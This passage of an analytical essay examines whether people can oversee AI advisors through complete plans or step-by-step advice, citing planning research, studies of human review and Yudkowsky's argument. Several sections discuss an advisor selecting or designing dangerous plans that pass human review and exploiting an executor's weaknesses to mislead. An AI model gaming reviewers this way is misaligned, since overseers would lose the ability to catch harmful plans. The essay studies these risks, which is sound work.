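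The memory required rises to doubly exponential when observation is partial and goals refer to what the executor knows, such as "know which part is faulty". It falls to polynomial if the plan must also have no single course that is very long. Bonet returned to the subject in a journal article, *Conformant plans and beyond* (2010).

These proofs assume that the limit k is fixed and that looking is an explicit step in the plan. Bonet counts branch points along each path through the plan, not across the whole plan. The plan may split at each point into as many branches as there are possible situations, so a plan with only two branch points per path can still be too long to read.

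### Planning for what should happen

An advisor can avoid the tree by planning as if it knew what would happen and making a new plan if it turns out to be wrong. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that works this way and won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004. The winning version assumed that every action would have its most likely result. A later version treated each possible result as a separate action, so it planned as if it could choose the result it wanted. Both versions used a fast ordinary planner to find one sequence of actions, followed it until something unexpected happened, then planned again from there.

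The competition gave each program 30 attempts at each problem. In five problems about delivering boxes, a lorry might drive to the wrong city but could always drive on to the right one. Both versions succeeded in every attempt. In another problem, a car could take a route with spare tyres along the way or a route without any, and a puncture would strand the car if it had no spare. If a planner doesn't account for punctures, spare tyres don't affect its choice of route. Both versions succeeded in only 7 of 30 attempts, while another program succeeded in all 30.

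The results show that replanning can do very well when people can recover from surprises, but contingency plans may still be needed. Yoon and colleagues thought most of the competition's problems had not tested the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. The program also doesn't guarantee the quality of its plans. In a test on the blocks problems from the 2006 competition, it used about twice as many actions as another program that solved all of them.

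An advisor using this method gives people a list short enough to read in full. The list may look complete, but whether it is safe depends on events it doesn't mention. The competition's computer also sent the program the exact new situation after every action, whereas an advisor has to rely on the person carrying out the plan to notice anything unexpected and describe it.

### Ways to shorten a plan

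The same next step is often right after different results, so an advisor can merge those branches of the plan. Suppose a technician adjusts a machine ten times, and after each adjustment the reading is too low, correct or too high. If the next adjustment depends only on the latest reading, the plan needs one first action and three versions of each of the other nine, or 28 written actions instead of the 29,524 needed without merging. Readers have far less to check, but they must confirm that each merged instruction is right for everyone who reaches it. For example, "Close the old payroll system" is safe only for a company whose tests have all passed, so the merged plan must not send any other company to that step.

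Loops can shorten a plan even more. Rintanen gives the example of throwing a die until it shows six. No finite tree can cover this, because it may take any number of throws, but a loop covers it in one line. A reader checking the loop has to ask whether it will end and what each repetition uses up. The chance of still having no six is about 16% after ten throws and 1% after 25. Extra throws of a die hardly matter, but a loop that gives a patient another dose needs a limit. NASA does not allow loops in the rover's plans, because the rover has less energy and time after every action and so is never in the same situation twice.

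General rules also cover many cases in a few words. "Ask a manager to approve any payment above £10,000" applies even to payments that nobody has foreseen. People can check whether the rule is sensible more easily than they can check all its consequences, so they may miss that it lets someone make two payments of £9,000 without approval. As with the chess principles, the executor has to recognise when a rule applies and decide which one to follow when two conflict.

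An advisor can leave out unlikely results. Suppose that after each of the first nine actions in a ten-action plan, the expected result has a 90% chance and each of two possible surprises has a 5% chance. The plan can cover every course of events that has no more than a set number of surprises.

| Surprises covered | Written actions | Reading time at one minute each | Chance that the plan covers what happens |
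|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 minutes | 39% |
| Up to one | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 77% |
| Up to two | 580 | 9 hours 40 minutes | 95% |
| Up to three | 2,260 | 37 hours 40 minutes | 99% |
| All | 29,524 | 492 hours | 100% |

A plan with 2% of the written actions therefore covers 95% of what may happen. This is probably the strongest answer to the claim that complete plans are too long to read, at least for tasks of moderate length with fairly predictable results. Leaving out unlikely results does not work when every result is equally likely. Unlikely results can also be the most harmful, like the puncture on the road without spares, so an advisor should leave out a result only if it is both unlikely and tolerable. Readers who want to check that decision need a list of the omitted results.

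The advisor can cover all the missing branches with one sentence telling the executor to stop and ask again if something happens that the plan doesn't cover. But the people who approved the plan won't have seen the advice the executor gets after asking. If surprises are common, most of the advice will arrive this way, and the plan becomes the start of step-by-step advice. The instruction is also useless where stopping is dangerous, such as halfway through an operation. How far a plan should run before the executor has to ask again is a separate design choice.

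Lastly, the advisor could supply a small policy, written as a computer program, that reads each observation and chooses the next action. With it would come a mathematical proof that, in a stated model of the world, the program always stays within limits people have written down. A computer can check such a proof however long it is, so nobody has to read the tree or understand how the program makes its choices.

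People still have to check the model and the limits. Engineers can probably write both down for a pump that must keep a tank between two levels. They are much harder to write down for an advisor that deals with people, because nobody has a formal definition that separates honest persuasion from manipulation. A proof also doesn't cover events that the model leaves out. Even so, this method partly answers Soares's worry about a plan that runs a reasoner, because people would know some of the reasoner's properties before they ran it.

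### Tasks that need few branches

A plan can be short when the person carrying it out has little to find out. Most actions in the payroll transfer have known effects, so forty instructions may be enough, with a few branches for failed tests.

A plan for diagnosis can also need few branches, even if it involves many tests. Rintanen shows that if the effects of actions are certain, a plan's branches can only divide up the possibilities that existed at the start. The laboratory has four possible faults, so its plan can never have more than four courses that the team could follow. A full tree of ten tests with three results each would have 59,049 combinations of results, but at most four of them could occur. Four courses of ten tests contain at most 40 written tests. The limit helps less when faults can combine, because twenty parts that may each be sound or broken give about a million starting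 points.

Some investigations need no branches until the end. Bonet uses the game Mastermind, in which a player tries to find a secret sequence of colours and learns after each guess how close it was. With three positions and three colours, a fixed list of three guesses always gives enough information to identify the sequence. Bonet's branching strategy for the same game contains eight guesses, though a player makes only a few of them. The laboratory team could likewise do the control run, the primer test and the run with fresh enzyme on the same day. Each of the four faults produces a different pattern of bands and blanks, so the team needs only the three tests and a table of four repairs. It may do a test it did not need, but it never has to decide which test to do next.

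Tasks that keep creating new uncertainty need the most branches. Customers, patients and the weather can do something unexpected at every step, so the number of possibilities grows as the work goes on. Merging branches may still keep the plan short if each surprise leads back to a familiar situation, as when a lorry in the wrong city needs only a new route. This is harder in research, where a result may raise a question nobody had asked before. Opponents have a reason to do whatever the plan does not cover, so its author cannot safely leave out a move just because it used to be rare.

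## How human speed and human error limit what advice can achieve

People need time to read advice, and they do not always carry it out correctly. This limits what an advisor that works only through people can achieve. The form of its advice affects both how long people take to read it and how often they make mistakes.

### The time each design takes

Suppose an executor carries out n actions. With step-by-step advice, each action involves a delay c while the executor reports the last result and the advisor replies, a time r for reading the advice and deciding whether to follow it, and a time a for acting. The total is

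T(steps) = n × (c + r + a).

With a complete plan, the executor reads everything once, which takes a time R, and then acts:

T(plan) = R + n × a.

A machine working without human approval finishes 1,000 one-second actions in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds on each action before the machine performs it, the work takes about 8.6 hours, even if the advisor replies instantly. Doubling the machine's speed would then save only about eight minutes.

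Someone who reads a complete plan just as carefully also spends 8.3 hours on it, but all of that comes before the first action. This helps in an emergency, because people can read the plan weeks earlier and then act in 17 minutes. Branches reduce the advantage, since a careful reader must also read instructions that nobody will carry out. If the plan contains N written instructions, then R = N × r, and the complete plan takes less time overall only if

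N / n < 1 + c / r.

If each instruction takes 30 seconds to read and step-by-step advice adds a 15-second delay per step, a complete plan saves time only if it contains fewer than 1.5 written instructions for each one the executor carries out. The laboratory document contains seven instructions for every three carried out, so a team that checked all of it would spend longer than a team advised one step at a time. If each test takes an afternoon, neither team would notice the difference.

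How much the reading matters depends mostly on how long the actions take.

| Time per action | 1,000 actions with no reading | With 30 seconds of reading for each | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 8.6 hours | 3,000% |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 175 hours | 5% |
| 1 day | 1,000 days | 1,000 days and 8 hours | 0.03% |

In financial markets, a trader who spends 30 seconds reading advice may be acting on a price that no longer exists. In cyber defence, an attacking program that tries something new every second will make 30 attempts while a defender spends the same time reading how to stop the first. Defenders can approve a rule in advance and let software apply it, but then the software, rather than a person, is acting on the advice. By contrast, doctors running a clinical trial may wait months to see whether a drug works, and builders wait days for concrete to harden.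 An extra day of reading would lengthen a two-year trial by about 0.1%.

Advising one step at a time can delay even slow work if each exchange with the AI is also slow. If a committee that meets once a week has to approve every step of the payroll transfer, forty instructions will take forty weeks, whereas the committee could approve a complete plan at one meeting.

### Why tools might give way to agents

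In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen responded to proposals such as Karnofsky's tool AI. He argued that systems that act for themselves will outperform and displace those that only advise, because people in the loop slow the work down and make mistakes, and because a system that can choose its own actions also learns better.

Gwern's argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. His example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the program can make decisions at most twice as fast. In the 1,000-action case, the person accounts for 30/31 of the time. An infinitely fast machine would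 speed up the work by about 3%, while removing the person would make it 31 times faster. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person, and Gwern thought this could justify using an AI that was worse in other respects.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, after its software began placing orders that nobody intended. Gwern did not find this very surprising, because a high-speed trading firm cannot involve many people in its decisions and stay profitable, and when something goes wrong, people struggle to understand the fault before the losses mount.

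People also add errors. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to programs and chose between their suggestions. From around 2007, he writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, and people now mainly prepare opening moves. Chess suits his argument unusually well because the program sees the whole board and nobody disputes who won. A hospital manager, by contrast, may know something about the patients that the advisor doesn't.

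The argument about learning is that an agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, as a tool does, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. As Gwern notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The comparison also covers only how well a system does its task, not the harm its wrong actions might cause.

Gwern adds examples in which choosing what to observe next makes learning more efficient. Researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after testing a fraction of the people a fixed-size trial would need. They can also assign more people to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate, which can improve precision by 50% or more compared with using equal groups.

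The AI does not need to act for itself in these examples. A step-by-step advisor could study each result and tell the doctors which treatment to try next, and the doctors' reading time would hardly matter. A plan without branches could not adapt to the results. This part of Gwern's argument therefore supports step-by-step advice over a fixed list if the work is slow. It favours agents when learning takes millions of attempts, because no person could carry them all out.

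Language models are a partial exception to the argument about learning. They gained much of their ability by predicting text that people had written, without choosing what to read or trying anything out. Developers later trained them to act. Gwern himself remarks on how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

His economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a simpler version of it, that companies build agents because their users want them. Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the change, but he expected the economic pressure to remain. That pressure is probably weakest for physical work, because an AI can't replace a laboratory technician without a robot that can do the technician's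 job.

### When people can't review fast enough

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI produces code faster than people can check it. The paper studies a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. It measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

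The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

People did not review twice as fast. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests at first and 21% later. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. After the first human review, pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to be adopted than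 others of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

When human review became the slowest part of the process, the company let more of the work bypass it, under the pressure that Gwern described. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimated that AI had increased a developer's output about 1.5 times, far less than the 31-fold speed-up in the case of the 1,000 actions. Developers still have to decide what to build, attend meetings and fix old systems, and AI may not shorten that work much.

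Losing human review did not visibly lower quality. After adopting AI-written code, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and their code did not seem to need more repairs. But these coarse measures can miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The size of the gain is also uncertain and may be smaller elsewhere, because the company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

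Academic reviewers face a similar problem. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing papers, though the essay offers no measurements. An AI advisor can produce long plans just as easily, and if its users respond as the software company did, they will have another AI read the plans.

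### What people lose between advice and action

An advisor can know the right answer and still leave the person who asks no better off. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this with medical advice in a randomised trial published in 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in Great Britain and gave each of them one of ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain during pregnancy, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Language models working alone did far better on the scenarios than people who had the models' help.

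The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), users often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong information in return. Advice helps only if the person describes the situation properly, the advisor answers correctly, and the person understands the answer and acts on it correctly. If each of these four steps independently goes right 90% of the time, all four go right only about 66% of the time.

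People in the medical trial only had to reach a decision. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could also do the work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

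The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two groups differed more in how far they got. In the cell task, people with language models succeeded more often than the others (68.8% against 55.3%) and finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people finished than expected, so the trial was too small to settle whether the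 models helped.

Some of the failures began with the models, which often gave wrong sequences and materials when participants asked for help with assembling DNA. The people who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean.

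Participants with access to the models could ask for complete plans or step-by-step advice, and the trial did not compare the two. The internet group relied on protocols and videos that nobody could adapt to their results, while the model group could also report a result and ask what to do. The model group's faster progress in the cell task is weak evidence that such exchanges help.

Language models may help people less with physical work than with work on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and computer tasks from about 5% to over 17%, and none of the tasks involved laboratory work. However, the tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the difficulty of physical work may explain only part of the difference in results.

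When the laboratory trial began in June 2025, participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. They gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, near the end. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, which may make fewer mistakes about DNA, and people have had more practice using them. The result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models, and no research group appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models by October 2026.

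### Choosing moves that a partner can follow up

The best plan for an expert may not be the best advice for someone less skilled. Chess players who copy a strong program's move often can't follow it up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) looked for programs that would choose moves a weaker partner could continue from.

In one of their games, each side has a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays. The weak program is Maia, which imitates human players. This version was trained on the games of people in roughly the bottom fifth of players on an online chess site. In the other game, the strong program names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses which move to make with it. This is closer to advice, because the weaker player makes the final choice.

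The strong program on the opposing side was Leela, an open-source program modelled on the superhuman chess program AlphaZero. The researchers built three rivals to Leela that took the partner's weakness into account. One of them, for the coin-toss game, considered the four possible combinations s of who might play the next two moves, and chose the move m with the best average chance of winning, w:

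m* = arg max ¼ Σ w(m, s).

With Maia as its partner, this program scored 66.5% against Leela and Leela's Maia partner, counting a draw as half a win. It scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess without partners. All three rivals beat Leela's team in both games, although they were much weaker players on their own.

The rivals won partly by helping their partners and partly by setting problems that the other side's weak player handled badly. A program that can predict a weak player's mistakes can use those predictions to help a partner or trap an opponent. Likewise, an advisor that understands its executor's weaknesses could use that understanding to give clearer advice or to mislead.

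The partners in that research were programs, but *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 20 human players in 600 games. In each game, the researchers made one move for the player, who then had to finish alone. In some games, they chose the move that the chess program Stockfish rated best, assuming strong play afterwards. In others, they chose the move with the best predicted result if a person of that player's strength continued.

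For players rated below 2000, the move chosen for a human gave significantly better results than Stockfish's move. Among the weakest players, the gap was more than 35 percentage points. Stronger players did equally well with either. The researchers picked positions where they expected a large difference. In simulated games from ordinary positions, a single well-chosen move improved results over Stockfish's by only 0.3% to 2.5%. They also imposed the moves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept such advice.

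The result changed when advice came often. In simulations, Stockfish's moves did better once the program advised the weakest players on more than about half of their moves, or the strongest on more than about 5%. A difficult move causes less trouble if the program will also supply the next one.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose move A wins 95% of the time if the advisor guides every later move, but only 40% if the player continues alone. Move B wins 80% of the time with guidance and 70% without. If q is the probability that the guidance continues, A is the better choice only when

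0.95q + 0.40(1 − q) > 0.80q + 0.70(1 − q),

which means that q must be more than two-thirds.

A complete plan should therefore use steps that the executor can carry out alone, even if an expert would do better with others. A step-by-step advisor can recommend harder steps, but these make people more dependent on it. Suppose the payroll advisor tells the company to convert its records with a program that nobody on the staff understands. The company can still refuse the next instruction, but its staff may then be unable to pay anyone. Converting the records in an ordinary spreadsheet would be slower, but the staff could finish without the advisor, so the company could stop following its advice with less risk. Hamade and colleagues had a similar aim in chess, where a weaker player had to be able to take over at any moment.

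### Recovering from mistakes

People will sometimes make mistakes even with advice that suits their skills. Suppose a member of the laboratory team forgets to add the enzyme to the control run. The gel is blank, so the team follows the document's instruction to repeat the run with fresh enzyme. This time the team member adds the enzyme and a band appears, so the team follows the next instruction and throws away the old enzyme, which was good. The original fault, in the sample or the primers, is still there. The instructions led to the wrong repair because they relied on people carrying out every test correctly.

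If the team reported the missing enzyme, a step-by-step advisor could correct this by telling the team to repeat the control run with the original enzyme. But if the team reported only a blank gel, the advisor would probably give the same instruction as the document. It might do better by asking what went into the tube before choosing the next test.

Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step and d the chance that the executor notices and reports it. Assume that the advisor can repair every reported mistake, and that any other mistake ruins the task. The chance of success over n steps is

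P = (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ.

For forty steps with a 3% chance of a mistake at each, the results are:

| Share of mistakes reported | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Half | 55% |
| Nine in ten | 89% |

The first row also applies to a fixed plan if the executor cannot repair anything alone. Real executors often can, and a complete plan may help them by showing what each step is for. Someone who knows that the control run tests the enzyme is more likely to see why skipping that run matters. The plan can also include checks, such as counting the payroll records after copying them, though every check adds a branch for people to read.

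Reporting introduces errors too, as the medical trial showed. If each of forty reports has a 1% chance of misleading the advisor badly enough to ruin the task, the 89% in the table falls to about 59%. Misreading a result can also lead someone to follow the wrong branch of a contingency plan. Step-by-step advice therefore helps most when people can see their mistakes, describe them accurately, and still undo the damage. If someone pays the wrong account, for example, reporting the mistake is little use if the bank cannot recover the money.

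Researchers could measure the difference by giving one group a complete plan and another step-by-step advice, planting the same mistake in both groups' work, and comparing how many people in each group finish correctly.

The ability to correct mistakes also makes harmful advice more likely to succeed. If people make mistakes at the rate in the table and nobody can repair them, a dangerous plan with forty steps will fail 70% of the time. An advisor that learns of nine in ten mistakes, so they can be repaired, could reduce the failure rate to 11%.

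## Whether people can recognise a dangerous plan by reading it

People who ask for a complete plan want reviewers to stop a dangerous one before anyone acts, rather than rely on mistakes in carrying it out that might happen to stop it. Reviewers can miss the danger if the plan is too long, if they don't understand its science, if the harm is a side effect the plan doesn't mention, or if the advisor picked the plan because it looks good.

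Suppose a hospital's plan for moving to a new building has 2,000 instructions. In instruction 310, electricians work on the mains supply on a Friday night, and in instruction 1,740, a contractor takes away the backup generator the same evening. Any electrician who saw the two instructions together would object, but they are a hundred pages apart and different people read them.

A reader can also miss the danger in a plan that is only two lines long. Suppose a plan tells a caretaker to scrub a floor with bleach and then, while it is wet, with an acidic limescale remover. A chemist would see that the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A caretaker who doesn't know this could reread the plan carefully and notice nothing wrong.

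A farmer asks an AI how to drain a wet field and understands every word of the plan it gives him. The ditches will drain the field, but they will also flood a village downstream, which the plan doesn't mention. The farmer knows enough to foresee the flood, but nothing prompts him to think of it.

Suppose an advisor drafts a hundred plans for cutting the hospital's costs and gives the managers the one it expects them to like best. The managers never see the drafts whose savings look dangerous. But the advisor may well choose a draft that drops an inspection which matters once in ten years, because that draft saves money and looks fine. This can happen even if the advisor isn't trying to deceive anyone.

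More readers and more time help with a long plan, and an expert helps with the chemistry. For the village, reviewers have to think of the right questions themselves, because nothing in the text suggests them. Selection is the hardest problem to address, because every extra check becomes one more test that the chosen plan has passed.

### Yudkowsky's claim about pivotal plans

In 2022 Yudkowsky claimed that no AI output could both save the world and be simple enough for people to check before using it. He argued that if people already knew how to carry out the pivotal act he had in mind, they could do it now without the AI. The AI's plan must therefore rest on something they don't know, even if only that these actions lead to that result, and without that knowledge they cannot work out everything the actions will cause. He added that people could not foresee all the effects of plans made by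 a human of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them, so an AI whose plans they could fully foresee would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

The year before, Yudkowsky had pictured such a plan as a design for molecular machinery, with megabytes of instructions that small manipulators would repeat to lay trillions of atoms in place. A megabyte of English is roughly 170,000 words, or two novels, so a team could read several megabytes in a week. But the instructions would be a very long list of movements, and Yudkowsky thought no human could tell what they were all supposed to do.

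Yudkowsky also compared the reader to someone in the thirteenth century who receives a correct design for an air conditioner. That person couldn't tell from the design why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they haven't learned, but they could still build it and feel the air. Testing a design can replace understanding it when a failure only wastes materials, but Yudkowsky was worried about plans whose first failure would kill everyone.

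### When checking is easier than inventing

Few people can say which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anyone told the answer, 83 and 97, can check it in a minute. Readers can therefore sometimes check a plan that relies on a fact they didn't know. This is a gap in Yudkowsky's argument if it is meant to cover every kind of output.

The gap is smaller for plans that act on the world. Turning the faces is enough to check a solution to the puzzle because the puzzle has only one requirement. A plan has to reach its goal without doing serious harm along the way, and no one can list every possible harm. The farmer can confirm that the ditches will drain his field without learning what they will do to the village.

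Checking a plan is much easier than inventing one when people can write down beforehand everything they need from it, and when the deciding facts are in the text or already known to them. A school timetable, for example, can take days to construct, but a clerk can quickly confirm that no teacher is in two rooms at once. Nobody can read a new drug's side effects off its formula, but doctors can try it on a few volunteers and stop if it harms them. The molecular factory has none of these advantages unless people can first build a small part of it safely.

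Engineers approve a bridge without knowing every effect it will have. They check the design against rules about loads and materials, some of which exist because earlier bridges fell down. These checks require far less than the complete understanding Yudkowsky asked for, and they are good enough for most plans. But such rules come from failures that people survived, and a wholly new kind of plan has no such history. His claim is therefore plausible for the plans he had in mind but has little bearing on ordinary ones.

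### The arithmetic of screening

The earlier example of 1,000 plans assumed that reviewers never reject a good one, but real reviewers do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they pass 90% of good plans and 5% of dangerous ones. If a share g of all plans is good, the share of good plans among those they accept is

0.90g / (0.90g + 0.05(1 − g)).

This comes to 95% when half of all plans are good, but 15% when only one in a hundred is. Wentworth argues that acceptable plans are rare among the plans that would work, which is a reason to take the second case seriously.

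The same calculation is easier in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. A pass from a second, equally skilled group of reviewers would multiply them by 18 again and bring the share of good plans to 77%, but only if the two groups make their mistakes independently. The table keeps the pass rate for good plans at 90% and varies the pass rate for bad ones.

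| Dangerous plans that pass | Odds multiplied by | Good plans among those accepted, if half are good | If one in a hundred is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 15% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 3% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 56% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 1% |

If an advisor designs dangerous plans to pass review, the reviewers will perform as in the lower rows of the table. The advisor can write many drafts and submit only the one it predicts they will accept. If each dangerous draft has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of fifty would pass. An honest good plan passes at the first attempt about as often, so the reviewers would learn almost nothing from the fact that a plan had passed. If dangerous plans passed more often than good ones, approval would be evidence that a plan was dangerous.

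Fifty drafts of one plan share many faults, so their chances of passing review are not independent, and the advisor's predictions will sometimes be wrong. Reviewers can also make prediction harder by keeping some of their tests secret. Yudkowsky is pessimistic because people's errors follow regular patterns, so a system that learns to predict their ratings exactly will also learn where they make mistakes.

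### An experiment with plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* measured how well ordinary users judge an AI's plans. The researchers recruited 347 people online and kept 248 after attention checks and a few other exclusions. Each person worked through six simulated errands and earned a five-pence bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result. There were four groups of about 60 people. In the first, the assistant planned and acted alone. The second group could edit the plan, the third could correct the actions during execution, and the fourth could do both.

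The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement and gave every necessary detail. The assistant's plans for the three low-risk errands all scored 5, while those for the three high-risk errands scored 2 or 3. One of the high-risk plans put two currency exchanges into a single step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained to the participants, so one exchange never happened.

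The table shows how many of the 127 people in the two groups that could not edit the plan said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. It also shows how often the errand came out right.

| Errand | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, assistant alone | Correct result, user edits plan and corrects actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card debt | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% | 75% |
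| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% | 52% |
| Changing an alarm | Sound | 94–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Booking flights | Sound | 84–87% | 98% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

Trust averaged about 87% for both the flawed plans and the sound ones. In the screening sum, a user's trust therefore left the odds that a plan was good unchanged. Across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. According to the researchers, the flawed plans looked as convincing as the rest because every plan had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the request.

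The plan for the credit card was flawed but usually worked, so people who trusted it were usually right about the result. The currency plan never worked unless somebody changed it, yet at least four in five people trusted it. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but when the assistant carried it out, it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have predicted from reading the plan.

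Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 who could, 104 changed at least one plan, though one participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The average grade of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to about 2.3, and some of the currency exchanges then succeeded. But people also damaged sound plans, whose average grades fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. When people could edit the alarm plan but not correct the actions, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%. Over all six errands, results were correct 54% of the time with the assistant alone, 47% when people only edited plans, 53% when they only corrected actions and 56% when they did both. These overall differences were not statistically significant. Involvement also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence.

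The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared in 2025. Current models would make fewer mistakes in errands like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The flaws would have spoiled an errand without hurting anyone. They were also all in the high-risk tasks, so the study cannot separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of the risk. Even so, it is a bad sign that people missed a flaw after a tutorial had covered the rule it broke.

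### Giving readers smaller questions

People may read a plan more critically if something makes them stop and think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) with 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI, which produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. A second group had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

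Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and it did not make the task feel harder. Yet users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an organisation that asked its reviewers which method they preferred might choose the less effective one. Combining the two exercises may have been useless or even harmful. A question about assumptions could prompt the farmer to ask where the water goes, but the experiment involved essays and similar writing, not dangerous plans.

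*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and breaks the document itself into small decisions. Its example is a website specification, which a non-expert can neither write nor fully check. The system splits the task into a tree of topics. At the end of each branch, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user may answer that they don't care or don't know. It summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them before moving on. It writes the full specification only after it has covered every topic.

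The researchers gave each simulated user a detailed specification, which an AI had generated from a real website, to serve as that user's hidden wishes. They then measured the share of the specification's requirements that the new document met. The table shows averages over 37 cases.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
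| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Compared with free conversation, the gains are 33%, 9% and 54%. The 54% gain with Gemini is partly due to how badly free conversation went with that model, since the gain over Gemini's own coding tool is 19%. The figure for GPT-5 may be too high, because the overall gap is 0.167 but the widest gap in any of the document's five parts is 0.128. When another model built websites from the documents, the share of requirements met rose from 0.338 to 0.656, according to an AI judge.

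A language model played the users in these tests. Its answers matched human annotators' answers 68% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. The researchers tried the method with only one real non-expert, on ten cases, and the documents again improved as the person answered more questions.

The method deals with the plan's length, and it partly makes up for the user's missing expertise by offering professional options the user would not have thought of. It helps much less against hidden harm. The AI writes the questions, so the user won't see a danger that they leave out, and a user who answers "don't know" leaves the choice to the system. For example, an AI advising on payroll could ask forty sensible questions about payslips and none about who can make payments. Zhou and colleagues warn that the process may amplify an early misunderstanding, and they don't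 intend it for safety-critical work.

### Planted errors and AI critics

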